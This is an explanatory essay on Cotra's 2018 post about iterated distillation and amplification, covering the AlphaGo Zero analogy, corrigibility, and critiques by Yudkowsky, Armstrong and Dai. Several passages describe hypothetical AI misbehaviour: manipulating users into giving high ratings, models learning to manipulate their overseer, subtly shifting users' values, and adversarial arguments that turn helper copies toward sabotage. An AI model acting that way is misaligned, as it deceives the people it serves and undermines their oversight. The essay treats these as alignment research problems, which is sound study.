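# Ajeya Cotra's 2018 explainer of iterated distillation and amplification

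## The problem the post sets out and its comparison with AlphaGo Zero

Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) is a proposed method for training AI systems to become more capable than people while staying aligned, meaning that they try to do what the people they work for want. A person does a task with help from many copies of a trained model. Developers then train a new model to reproduce the results, and the person starts again with copies of the new model. Paul Christiano, who was a researcher at OpenAI in 2018, came up with the idea. The name comes from Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds AI safety research and other causes.

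Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* appeared as a guest post on Christiano's blog, ai-alignment.com, on 4 March 2018. The next day, habryka (2018) linked to it on the discussion site LessWrong, in *Explanation of Paul's AI-Alignment agenda by Ajeya Cotra*, and called it "very understandable and quite compelling". The full text reappeared at the end of November on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, a companion site for technical research.

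### The trade-off between alignment and capability

Cotra imagines developers training a learner, A, to be a good personal assistant. She assumes that A could become far better at this than any human if somebody could write down precisely what a good assistant does. Since nobody can, the developers have to pick some other training signal, and Cotra arranges the options along a spectrum from broad to narrow.

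At the broad end, people judge results and leave the model to work out how to achieve them. In broad reinforcement learning, the model acts in the world, people occasionally reward it according to how satisfied they are with the eventual consequences, and training adjusts the model to maximise its expected total reward. In broad inverse reinforcement learning, the model observes what people do and infers the deep, long-term values behind their behaviour, perhaps with the help of a detailed theory of human psychology and irrationality.

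Both techniques can find strategies that no human would have thought of. But whatever goal they end up with will be a proxy for what people care about, and Cotra warns that even an "almost" right proxy can have a disastrous optimum. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) give the example of user-reported satisfaction, which is easy to measure and may be a good proxy for long-term benefit to society. A system that maximises it, however, may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. They also argue that inverse reinforcement learning cannot settle which model of the human is right from behaviour alone, because nobody ever observes the ground truth about human preferences.

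The narrow techniques stay close to human judgment at every step. Imitation learning trains the model to do the task exactly as a human expert would, for example by training it to produce actions that a second model can't distinguish from the expert's. Narrow inverse reinforcement learning infers only near-term, instrumental values, such as wanting a free hour on Thursday, rather than what someone wants from life. Narrow reinforcement learning gives frequent rewards based on how reasonable a human finds each choice, rather than on its later results.

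These methods reduce the risk of misalignment a good deal because they keep the model within the range of known human behaviour, though Cotra notes that they do not eliminate it. They also limit what the model can do, since a model that faithfully copies a human's decisions cannot make better ones. IDA is meant to answer the question this raises: if developers can only align systems that narrowly replicate people, how could they build an aligned system much more capable than the best humans?

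One commenter doubted that narrow reinforcement learning is as safe as its place on the spectrum suggests. A model that earns reward for reasonable actions might bring about situations in which some action is particularly reasonable, like a villain who creates a public threat in order to be seen defeating it. Christiano replied that this depends on the time horizon and on how people calculate the reward. Let $V(s)$ be a human's intuitive sense of how good a situation $s$ is, and let the reward for moving from $s_0$ to $s_1$ be $V(s_1) - V(s_0)$. Creating the threat then costs as much as defeating it earns. But, as the objection continued, these differences cancel when one adds them up over a whole episode:

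$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big] = V(s_T) - V(s_0)$$

The model again maximises the value of the state it ends up in, which narrow reinforcement learning was meant to avoid. Christiano did not dispute the sum. He answered that the aim is roughly human-level behaviour under human-level oversight, and that optimising $V$ over short horizons seems fine for that purpose. In broad reinforcement learning, by contrast, people use observable consequences to evaluate actions they cannot understand. This seems a fair answer, but it makes narrowness a matter of degree, because the narrow technique becomes the broad one if the developers lengthen the horizon enough.

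### How AlphaGo Zero improves on itself

Cotra's way out of the trade-off borrows from a Go program. DeepMind (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero on 18 October 2017. It had learned by playing against itself, beginning with random moves, and it beat an earlier champion-defeating version of AlphaGo by 100 games to 0. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, explain the method. A single neural network takes in a board position and puts out two things. One is $p$, a probability for each possible move. The other is $v$, an estimate of whether the player to move will win, which training pushes towards +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Learning then goes round in a loop:

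1. To choose a move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a look-ahead procedure, for 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation walks from the current position down a tree of possible continuations. At every branch it takes the move with the largest $Q + U$, where $Q$ is the average value found so far behind that move and $U$ is a bonus that grows with the network's $p$ for the move and shrinks the more often the search has already tried it. When the walk arrives at a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it, and the resulting $v$ goes into the averages of all the moves on the path.
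2. The program counts how often the search passed through each move available in the current position. These counts, turned into probabilities, are $\pi$. They usually pick out much stronger moves than $p$ does. The program plays a move drawn from $\pi$.
3. When the game is over, the rules determine the winner. For each position in it, $z$ is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost.
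4. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ so that $p$ comes closer to $\pi$ and $v$ comes closer to $z$. The next games use the improved network.

The fourth step minimises this loss:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The term $(z-v)^2$ is the squared error of the network's forecast of the result. If $v$ was 0.2 and the player lost, the squared error is $(-1-0.2)^2 = 1.44$. The term $-\pi^{\top}\log p$, the cross-entropy, sums over all moves and is smallest when $p$ equals $\pi$. If a position has only two sensible moves, and the network gives them probabilities of 10% and 90% while the search gives them 80% and 20%, the cross-entropy is about 1.86. It falls to 0.50 once the network's probabilities match the search's. The last term, with $c = 10^{-4}$, penalises large weights, which keeps the network from overfitting to particular games.

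Cotra describes the search as an amplification of $p$ because it uses the network many times to choose better moves than the network would alone. The network is a distillation of the search because it learns to predict the search's results without running it. Better predictions improve the search, which then gives the network better results to learn from. The process ends at what Cotra calls a fixed point, where $p$ can no longer learn how running the search would change its probabilities. IDA keeps this loop but replaces the search algorithm with a person, so amplification consists of a human delegating parts of a task to copies of the model.

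Cotra names expert iteration as the other close relative of IDA. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) developed it in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, using Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. They call the slow tree search the expert and the fast network the apprentice, and compare them to deliberate reasoning and intuition in people. In their analysis, learning speed depends on how far the improved expert is ahead of the apprentice and how much of that lead the next apprentice recovers. IDA's progress would likewise depend on how much is gained in amplification and how much is lost in distillation.

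### What amplification adds, in numbers

Silver and colleagues trained a larger version of AlphaGo Zero for 40 days and entered it in a tournament twice, once with its search and once as the network alone, which played the move it gave the highest probability. The ratings are on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead corresponds to winning 75% of games.

| Player | Elo rating |
| --- | --- |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
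| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

Search adds 2,130 Elo points. If the usual Elo formula holds over so large a gap, the bare network would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search. Some of the gap arises because the tournament allowed 5 seconds a move, while self-play had used 0.4, so the figure overstates the lead of the search that the network had learned to copy. Even so, the gap is hard to reconcile with Cotra's remark that $p$ achieves "comparable performance" to the search. It also suggests that the fixed point is the stage at which the network cannot absorb any more, even though searching still helps. However, the bare network, which looks no moves ahead, came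 within 100 points of AlphaGo Fan, which did search, so distillation had preserved a great deal.

The Hex experiments separate the two steps more clearly. Anthony and colleagues first trained a network to imitate a plain tree search of 10,000 simulations per move. The final network won 87 of 162 games against that search, so distillation did give comparable performance here. They then used the network to guide the search, and the guided search beat the plain one in 97% of games. Consulting the network halved the search's speed, but extra computing time cannot explain the result, because a plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of games against the original.

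### The missing win-or-lose signal

So the loop works in board games. Whether this is much evidence about IDA depends on why it works there, and Cotra's summary leaves out an important part of the reason. She mentions only a "policy network", the part that produces $p$. A reader who had gone back to the Go paper found this confusing, since AlphaGo Zero has one network for both outputs, and a reply confirmed that it does. The omission of $v$ matters more than the number of networks, because it also leaves out the fact that AlphaGo Zero learns from who won.

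The cross-entropy term in the loss function trains the network to match the search, which itself relies mostly on the network. Only $z$, the result of the game, comes from outside the network and the search. Without the term $(z-v)^2$, the loop would be more or less the one Cotra describes, in which a model learns to imitate a larger process built from itself. The search would then be averaging the outputs of an untrained $v$, except in simulations that reached the end of a game, and there would be little reason to expect $\pi$ to be better than $p$. Game results also protect the loop against bad rounds of training, because a new network takes over the production of training games only if it wins more than 55% of 400 test games against the current best one.

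The Hex example shows that a program can do without $v$, but it still needs the results of games. The version that won 97% of its games was guided by move probabilities alone, which is close to Cotra's description. But each of its simulations played on to the end of a game, where the rules of Hex determined the winner.

IDA has no external objective, which Christiano and colleagues call the "key difference" between their method and expert iteration. The standard for a good answer is implicit in how the human coordinates the copies of the model, through the choice of subquestions and the way the human combines the answers. The lack of an external objective is deliberate, since a task with a reliable score at the end would hardly need IDA.

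Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised this difference as an objection within two weeks of Cotra's post. Yudkowsky (2018), in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, argues that what keeps AlphaGo aligned is "the crisp formal loss function at the end of the MCTS". To show what happens without one, Yudkowsky imagines a recurrent network, one that feeds its internal state back into itself, whose Go moves get somewhat better the longer it runs. A naive amplifier trains a second network to jump straight to the state that the first reaches after 100 rounds, runs it for another 200 rounds from there, trains a network to jump to that result, and so on. This need not keep producing better Go, even though the original network was choosing moves in order to win. If the original does not improve without limit however long it runs,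 the chain converges on whatever answer the network would have settled on anyway, or drifts, and nothing in the set-up measures whether the moves are getting better or worse.

Christiano's reply, printed within the same text, concedes that amplification does not work better than letting the human think for arbitrarily long. He does not find this a strong objection, because he thinks humans, even ones who each have only a short time, will eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions they face. The disagreement is therefore more about people than about Go. Yudkowsky thinks the method can only work if the thing it amplifies is already capable of being very smart in the limit. He allows that a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano might meet this condition, but doubts that copies who each work for a single day would.

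The point came up again when Christiano reposted an older essay on AlphaGo Zero to LessWrong in January 2019. Charlie Steiner commented that a simulated game of Go has a winner even if both players make bad moves, and that this provides a signal the model in IDA never gets. Gurkenglas asked whether IDA is not grounded too, since the chain of delegation must end with someone who has no model left to consult. Steiner agreed about the training data but thought the difference remained during amplification. Christiano granted that AlphaGo Zero is, in a real sense, "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable than iterated amplification in general, and added that this had been part of the motivation for running experiments.

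In those experiments Christiano and colleagues trained models on five artificial problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points, or working out where an item ends up after up to 64 rounds of the same shuffle. The model learned from a process that split each question into easier ones, passed these to the current model and combined the replies. The model never received the correct answers. Training was stable, and at worst modestly slower than ordinary training on the correct answers. This is some evidence that the loop can work without an outside score, but it is limited because a hand-written algorithm, rather than a human, did the splitting and combining. That algorithm was correct by construction, so the experiments leave open what happens when the only source of the objective makes mistakes.

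The comparison also fits poorly with the trade-off that Cotra began from. Silver and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero as pure reinforcement learning, which in Cotra's terms puts it at the broad end, since the program is rewarded once a game, for the outcome, and is free to find its own way there. They also took the narrow approach, training the same kind of network to predict the moves of human experts. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player beat it within its first 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero went on to prefer corner sequences that nobody had known before. These results illustrate the limit on imitation well, but the program got past that limit by optimising an outcome, which was safe because winning is the whole goal in Go and not a proxy for it.

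### Why Christiano uses the comparison all the same

Christiano had drawn the comparison before Cotra, in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, published on 19 October 2017, one day after DeepMind's announcement. That essay does include $v$. (It also says that the program plays games out to see who wins as part of its search, which is wrong for AlphaGo Zero, though right for earlier versions.) Christiano is interested in the form of the algorithm. An ordinary reinforcement learner needs a reward function, and it is unclear where to get one that faithfully tracks what people care about. AlphaGo Zero can instead be seen as a procedure that takes a way of improving a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and applies it until the policy stops changing. If someone found a way of improving a policy that also preserved its alignment, the same procedure would yield policies that are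 both powerful and aligned. Researchers could also test a candidate method directly in AlphaGo Zero's architecture, and if powerful AI systems turned out to resemble AlphaGo Zero, much of this work would apply to them.

Christiano wants a different improvement step from tree search, which the essay says would not preserve alignment if used to achieve a simple goal in the real world. The essay doesn't explain why, but a commenter called Ofer suggested a reason in the later discussion. MCTS maximises whatever computable utility function it is given, and strong enough optimisation of an imperfect function leads away from what people want. This is Cotra's worry about broad training applied to the amplification step. Christiano suggests letting the policy "think longer" instead, which might make it both smarter and more aligned if it starts out close enough to aligned and in some sense "wants"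 to be.

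## The training loop and the three assumptions behind it

### Two rounds with a personal assistant

Cotra explains the loop with the personal assistant from the start of the post. In the first round, a human, H, trains A[0] by imitation to understand instructions in English, write emails, and put together a meeting schedule as H would. A[0] can't do anything that H can't, but it runs much faster, and H can run many copies at once.

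H then goes back to the job with these copies as staff. One works out the best time for the client's recurring team meetings, another decides what to order the client for lunch, and another balances the client's budget. Each answer is roughly as good as what H would have reached alone with more time, and H can combine them into better decisions than an unaided person would make. Cotra calls the combination of H, the copies, and aids such as external memory Amplify(H, A[0]). It takes far more time and money than a single call to A[0].

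In the second round, developers train A[1] to reproduce quickly what Amplify(H, A[0]) produces slowly. One copy of A[1] should now handle the meetings, the lunch and the budget as well as H and the whole staff did. H gets copies of A[1] as the new helpers, and Amplify(H, A[1]) supplies the training signal for A[2]. In pseudocode:

```
def IDA(H):
    A ← random initialization
    repeat:
        A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A))
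```

Distill uses narrow techniques to train an AI on a task that its overseer already knows how to do. Amplify is an interactive process in which the human calls on the AI many times. Cotra describes both as parts of a template to be filled in, which requires capabilities that nobody had in 2018, including the imitation learning in the example.

### What confused readers

The pseudocode starts from a random model, while the story starts with H training A[0]. H can ignore a useless helper and do the work alone, so the first pass through the loop already amounts to Distill(H), which one reader thought should be the first line because a random model can't help H. Christiano and colleagues describe the start of training in the same way.

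In Cotra's scheme, H is the same person throughout, and the overseer changes because H gets better helpers. The overseer after Amplify(H, A[0]) is therefore Amplify(H, A[1]). Cotra writes that Amplify(H, A[0]) "takes over the role of H as the overseer," which another reader took to mean that the program should overwrite H with the amplified system. That would make the next overseer Amplify(Amplify(H, A[0]), A[1]).

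Another confusion comes from Cotra's mistaken assumption that A[0] reaches "nearly human-level capabilities". A commenter called this misleading, citing a discussion between Vladimir Slepnev and Christiano in which Christiano said he "will probably correct it". The copies on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum still contain the sentence. According to the correction in a later LessWrong comment, the first model will be better than people in some respects and worse in others, and not "basically human" in any sense.

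If A[0] is poor at budgets, H can't rely on it for budgets, and it may take many rounds before the model matches a person at nearly everything. One LessWrong commenter gives a rough sense of the number by leaving out distillation and assuming that each round doubles a person's thinking time, starting from one day. After 13 rounds the person has $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ days, or about 22 years, which might be enough to learn whatever another adult knows. Developers could also try to reach human level in one round by collecting far more examples from H, but the commenter expects this to be much less efficient than alternating between better examples and more training.

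### How quickly the imitated team grows

Suppose that the first model is a rock, which contributes nothing, and that every team consists of one human and two copies of the current model. This is another commenter's example. If training copies each team perfectly, and $h_n$ is the number of people whose joint work the model imitates after $n$ rounds, then

$$h_0 = 0, \qquad h_{n+1} = 1 + 2h_n, \qquad \text{so} \quad h_n = 2^n - 1.$$

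The model imitates 1 person after the first round, then 3, 7 and 15, and after ten rounds it imitates 1,023. H never has to deal with more than two helpers. (The count begins with the rock, so the model after one round is the one Cotra calls A[0].)

The commenter thought this version of IDA was safe because imitation is safe, but did not think the same of a version in which the team only scores the next model's answers and the model learns to maximise the score. Cotra's post allows both, since its narrow techniques include narrow reinforcement learning. In *List of resolved confusions about IDA* (2019), Wei Dai writes that summaries often present distillation as supervised learning (learning from examples of the right output), whereas Christiano and others working on IDA usually have reinforcement learning in mind. So the reassuring calculation above, with a thousand people at work, describes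 the version that researchers were less likely to mean.

### The three assumptions

Cotra lists three properties that seem necessary for IDA to produce aligned and highly capable systems, and adds that they are probably not sufficient:

1. Distillation preserves alignment. Given an aligned overseer, narrow techniques can produce a much faster model that behaves as the overseer would have, without introducing misaligned optimisation or losing important parts of what the overseer values.
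2. Amplification preserves alignment. Given an aligned model, there is some way of calling it many times within a larger process that reliably avoids introducing misaligned optimisation.
3. Some humans can amplify without limit. There is a threshold of general ability above which a person can eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve, given similarly intelligent assistants and unlimited memory and time. At least some human experts are above it.

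The assumptions about distillation and amplification together support an argument by induction. If H is aligned, then so is A[0], so is H working with copies of A[0], so is A[1], and so on for every later round. The assumption about human ability is needed to show that repeated rounds make the model more capable. Cotra expects the finished model to be competitive with conventionally trained ones in running costs, but leaves open whether training it would be affordable.

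### Whether alignment carries over to new tasks

In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018), Stuart Armstrong objects to the idea of "preserving" alignment, though he has no real objection to distillation, which he regards as an empirical matter. He argues that alignment is nearly always conditional. A spam filter, for example, is aligned as long as it has no influence over which messages people send or receive. Let T[n] be the tasks that A[n] attempts and P[n] the set of policies it can choose from, which stands for its power. Armstrong accepts that some process could probably ensure that, if A[n] is aligned on T[n] using P[n], its successor is too. But IDA needs the successor to be aligned on T[n+1] using P[n+1], because each round is meant to produce a model that does more and has more options. If A[0] schedules meetings faithfully, H still knows very little about a later model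 that negotiates the client's contracts and can move the client's money.

Cotra's definition of Distill partly answers this. A new model only learns tasks its overseer can already do, so new tasks first come up during amplification, when H works with copies of the old model. If H can divide each new task into pieces that all belong to T[n], the copies only have to do tasks on which they are aligned.

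Armstrong doubts that the pieces can be so self-contained. A copy whose job is to drive someone to an important meeting may have to decide whether it can run over a pigeon on the way, which depends on whether the bird is one of too many in a crowded city or the last male passenger pigeon. Giving every copy the full context would defeat the purpose of delegating, and writing a specification that settled all such trade-offs beforehand would be about as hard as fully solving alignment. So the objection still holds, but it applies to how H splits up the work, not to how the developers train the model.

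Yudkowsky's objection concerns the same step. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, he imagines good people operating the parts of a Turing machine, a simple device that can carry out any computation. Their goodness does not pass to the program the machine runs, because none of them can see what the program is doing. Yudkowsky is adapting John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules and the room as a whole gives sensible answers in Chinese.

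Christiano had described to Yudkowsky a large group of people who each live for a single day and pass messages around, with nobody understanding the whole. Yudkowsky does not see how such people, starting out with only arithmetic, could together invent Hessian-free optimisation, an advanced method for training neural networks, except by operating a larger intelligence that they don't understand. In that case they could not tell whether that intelligence was using the method for good or evil.

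Christiano agrees that aligned agents can together carry out unaligned optimisation, and says he isn't arguing that "a system made of aligned neurons is aligned". He thinks that misalignment results from specific optimisation pressures. He wants to start with weak agents free of these pressures, combine them in a way that adds capability without introducing such pressures, and repeat.

This is a better principle than the one Yudkowsky refuted, but it is also a condition that someone has to meet. When a commenter objected that such pressure exists even among ordinary people, whose interests differ from their employers', Christiano answered that removing it was a goal that had not yet been achieved. He named three possible sources of the pressure: humans deliberately optimising to stay competitive, selection among ideas that spread from person to person, and goal-directed behaviour that sometimes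 arises in the human policy itself.

Armstrong gives an example of how reasonable choices might produce manipulative models. H asks several copies of A[n] for a plan and stops the others as soon as one proposes a plan that H likes. Distillation then favours whatever wins H's approval fastest, and within a few more rounds the models could become extremely good at manipulating H. Armstrong thinks developers could easily fix this problem, but worries about problems nobody has thought of. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (July 2018) lists amplification without alignment failures among the problems that Christiano considered most important and still open.

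### Whether amplification can repair what distillation loses

Perhaps neither step has to be perfect. *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment* (AlexMennen, 2018) distinguishes alignment from capability in a Go program. A program that is trying to win but plays badly is aligned but not very capable, while one that expertly steers games towards some pattern on the board other than a win is capable but misaligned.

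AlphaGo Zero could go wrong in this way if its network gave high values to some bad positions, because the search would then look for ways to reach them. But the search also looks at what follows from those positions, and the program corrects the mistaken values as it goes. So amplification improves both alignment and capability. Distillation should reduce both, since the network only approximates the search. The program gets better overall, so the gains must exceed the losses. Mennen suggests IDA should aim for the same balance, with the human overseer making the corrections. Distillation may then do some damage, provided the next round of amplification can undo it.

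This standard is much easier to meet than perfect preservation, but it requires H to notice the damage. In Go, game results eventually expose a wrong value, but H has only human judgment to go on. A model that has learned to please H, as in Armstrong's example, would not appear to need correcting.

Rare failures also add up over many rounds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each round has an independent 1% chance of leaving a flaw that amplification does not repair. The chance of no such flaw after 50 rounds is $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%. If better oversight reduced the risk to 0.1% a round, that chance would rise to about 95%.

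### The algorithmic tests of October 2018

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five artificial problems, using a hand-written algorithm in place of H. To find where an item ends up after 13 rounds of the same shuffle, for example, the algorithm queries the model for the item's position after 6 rounds, queries it again for where an item starting at that position would be after 6 more, and looks up the last round directly.

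| Question | How the algorithm splits it | Calls to the algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where is an item after many rounds of a shuffle? | Ask about half the rounds, twice | 7,000 |
| What is the value of a variable defined through other variables? | Look up the definition, then ask for the variables in it | 6,000 |
| What is the label of the tree containing a given point? | Ask for a point on the way to the label, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
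| How far apart are two points in a network? | Ask for the first point on the path, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| What does a function add up to over all strings that match a pattern? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |

The number of calls matters because each one would take up a person's time in a real application. Christiano and colleagues kept the number low by training a second model to imitate how the algorithm chose subquestions and combined the answers. The second model then worked with the main model to produce most of the training examples. Ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers to learn the same problems, far too many to ask of an expert. Amplification took about twice as much computation per question. All the parts trained at the same time, so the main model was continually trained to match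 a slightly better version of itself, rather than in separate rounds as Cotra describes.

The main model was always somewhat less accurate than the amplified system it was imitating. The amplified system was slightly less accurate on problems of one depth than the model was on problems one level simpler, because it needed several correct answers in a row. Errors therefore carried over from level to level, but not badly enough to spoil the training. In the network problem, the algorithm also checked whether the model's proposed first step was next to the starting point, and returned a question mark if it wasn't. This check is a small working example of the repair Mennen has in mind, in a setting where mistakes are easy to detect.

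The experiments are weaker evidence about alignment. Every question had a single right answer, and the model learned from examples, although Christiano and colleagues expect many important applications to use a learned reward instead. The training questions also had to cover every subquestion that might come up. For real tasks the designer would have to arrange this, which is another form of Armstrong's problem of keeping the pieces within T[n]. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) explains that the team planned to use an actual human but had not yet done so because it would introduce complications.

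### Whether people can split up real tasks

The case for unlimited amplification by humans rests mostly on the idea that enough time can make up for slower thinking. Zhu argues in the FAQ that difficult insights are chains of easier ones. Suppose someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years, and that a person with an IQ of 160 needs 100 years to do what that thinker does in one. If the same ratio holds from 160 to 140 and from 140 to 120, someone with an IQ of 120 would need two billion years (2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100). The multiplication is valid only if a slower thinker, given enough time, can make every kind of progress that a faster one can, which is more or less what the argument is supposed to establish.

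Splitting the two billion years among many people raises a further difficulty. A LessWrong commenter imagined copies of Euclid in the loop, each with a few hours to work, and pointed out that in some areas of modern mathematics, learning the definitions alone would take all of that time. The copies could search mechanically through all possible proofs, but they might also find text that persuades the checker without proving anything. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's text, another commenter found it plausible that 100,000 scientists working for a week each could match one scientist working for a year, but doubted that ten million scientists working for ten minutes each could match one working for a week, unless they acted as "human transistors", as in Yudkowsky's Turing machine.

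Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful because the team of copies does not have to be efficient. If ten copies together do 10% better than one, the model can still learn from them. That seems right, but smaller gains mean more rounds, and each round is another chance for a flaw to go unnoticed.

Cotra referred readers to Ought, a non-profit that was gathering evidence on amplification with human participants. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, William Saunders (2018) suggests that such experiments would have to show, for example, that someone can solve a problem from a mathematics textbook in 15 minutes by delegating to people who don't know the material and who each have only 15 minutes with the book. One participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's text expected that within a year or two there would be good demonstrations of people splitting up hard tasks. When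 somebody asked about them two years later, the answer was "I think not". There had been reasonable progress on easier questions, including some in physics, but it was "much slower than I had hoped".

A commenter later defended Ought, arguing that it had probably never expected a small group to solve hard textbook exercises without additional tricks. Ought had discussed much larger teams from early on, which would automate some of the splitting and reuse stored results. If so, the lack of a demonstration may be due to the size of the teams rather than a limit on what people can divide up, but a small experiment cannot distinguish between the two.

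## What the post leaves out of Christiano's proposal

### Corrigibility

Cotra's post doesn't mention corrigibility, which Wei Dai considers "really central" to how the scheme is supposed to achieve alignment. Dai called the omission unfortunate in the comments on Armstrong's *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, which draws mainly on Cotra's post.

Christiano uses "corrigibility" to mean a disposition to help the user and keep the user in control, even without full knowledge of the user's values. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he writes that he wants such a system to help him find out whether he built the right AI and correct any mistakes, keep him informed about its behaviour, and leave him in effective control of his resources. It turns off when he presses the off button because that is what he wants at that moment.

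If each round of IDA has to preserve H's values, as Cotra assumes, even small errors are dangerous. An agent generally prefers successors that share its own preferences, so if A[0] learns a distorted version of H's values, the distortion will probably persist, and it may get worse if later models also fail to pass their values on correctly. A corrigible A[0] would instead prefer successors that share the overseer's preferences. Even a model that understands those preferences only roughly can tell that H would want it to understand them better.

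Christiano therefore describes corrigibility as a "broad basin of attraction", in which a model that starts close enough to the right behaviour tends to move closer. Values may still drift as H's team becomes more powerful, but the team will keep trying to correct the drift unless it is large enough to destroy corrigibility. The invented 1% risk per round from earlier would then cover only failures that large. Corrigibility also makes Armstrong's pigeon less of a problem, because a copy that doesn't know how much the pigeon matters can ask or act cautiously. A copy that asked about everything would be little help, though.

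*"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) separates two foundations of Christiano's programme: the intuition that people can build agents that only do what their supervisors would want, and IDA as a set of algorithms for building such agents. Cotra's post explains the algorithms but leaves out most of the intuition.

Dai was not sure that the intuition is correct. He argued that it requires H to be corrigible in the first place, so the method would fail if H were a religious fanatic. He also wrote that the hope that corrigibility is easier to learn than values, and more tolerant of errors, "may well be a mirage", because learning values had not seemed so hard at first either. Christiano is hopeful because predicting that a person doesn't want to be lied to doesn't require an accurate model of that person. But he grants that corrigibility learned from data could still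 fail in unfamiliar situations, as any learned behaviour can.

### Users with inconsistent values

Armstrong replied to Dai that corrigibility does not solve the inconsistency of human values, and expanded on this in *The limits of corrigibility* (2018). In his example, an ageing billionaire who wants to divide his money among his grandnephews asks his valet for the family photo albums. He won't have time to look at them all, so the valet can influence the will by choosing which photos go on top. A representative selection seems honest, but the right choice is less clear if the billionaire says he only cares about kindness, while the valet knows that he also values flattery and would admit it after gentle coaxing. Or the billionaire may want to give the money to a good charity but have only vague ideas about what makes one good, in which case whatever the valet teaches him about charities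 will help determine what he wants.

Armstrong concludes that a ban on manipulative methods would not be enough, because a persuasive enough AI could get the same result through a pleasant conversation. Developers would have to compare the outcome with what the person truly values, and working out those values is most of the problem that corrigibility was meant to avoid.

Christiano answered that the AI's intent is what matters. A user can ask it what it wants to achieve in a conversation. If it replies that it wants to change the user's mind, the user can object, and a corrigible AI will stop. An AI that hides its aim has to keep its story consistent through all the follow-up questions, which is a much more blatant failure. Armstrong was not satisfied, because a manipulative valet could truthfully say he was helping the billionaire write his will.

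Dai's version of the objection applies even to an AI with no hidden motive. An honest AI with a slightly biased grasp of moral philosophy might offer to explain the arguments for and against some value. The user could question it at length, find nothing wrong, and still come away with a mistaken view. The AI would then serve that new view because, as Christiano confirmed, it defers to the user as they are now, not as they were at the start. The basin of attraction can therefore move. Christiano accepted this and said he considers such problems real but lower priority. That is a reasonable way to divide up the work, but a corrigible assistant can still change what people want while keeping them in control.

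A team of corrigible copies can also fail to be corrigible. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines an overseer who asks what the user wants, receives a description of the user's values, and then asks which behaviour is best according to that description. Each question seems harmless, but together they produce an action optimised for an approximate model of the user's values, which is the danger Cotra associates with broad training. H therefore needs to know which ways of splitting up a task are dangerous, and Christiano writes that just "being sensible" won't do. He considers this an important unsolved theoretical problem.

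### How much the overseer sees

Cotra compares H to a chief executive who gets far more done by delegating to a large team. The copies receive whole jobs, such as balancing the client's budget. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders calls this high-bandwidth oversight. The overseer has between 15 minutes and a day, and can read as much of the material as fits into that time. Saunders mostly pictured IDA this way until he concluded that Christiano intends low-bandwidth oversight, in which the human bases each decision on only a very small piece of information.

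The restriction guards against attacks, which Christiano defines as messages that cause an agent to stop behaving cooperatively. An attack might be a misleading philosophical argument, a blackmail threat, or an input that exploits a quirk of human perception. More copies can help if failures are random, because copies that each go wrong on one day in a million will rarely go wrong together. But if an argument persuades one copy to sabotage the project, it will persuade ten identical copies as well. The corrupted copy can also pass the argument on, and a larger team is more likely to have a member who comes across such an argument.

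Christiano's remedy is to keep any copy from seeing enough at once to contain an attack. The overseer only processes inputs from a fixed, finite set, and passes longer material to other copies without looking at it. Let $k_A$ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person, and $k_0$ the complexity below which the team can't break questions down any further. If $k_0 < k_A$, the team can divide any input as complex as an attack into pieces that are too simple to be one. A group is then harder to attack than one person, and a group of groups is harder still.

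This only works if subquestions are simpler than the questions they come from. Christiano defines the complexity of a question $Q$ as $k(Q) = -\log \mu(Q)$, where $\mu(Q)$ is the probability that he would come up with $Q$ if he picked questions at random by various harmless methods. Half of the time, he picks a random question and then one of the $N$ subquestions that arise in answering it. A subquestion $Q'$ that can arise from the questions $Q_1, Q_2, \dots$ therefore satisfies

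$$\mu(Q') > \frac{1}{2N}\sum_i \mu(Q_i)$$

If $N$ is 16, $Q'$ is simpler than its parent as long as it could have come from at least 32 equally likely questions. Since $32 = 2^5$, $Q'$ has to leave out about five bits of information about the parent. For example, someone might ask for the date of an event to work out whether it helped cause the Great Depression or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. Christiano is sure this is not the right definition of complexity and expects researchers to find a better one.

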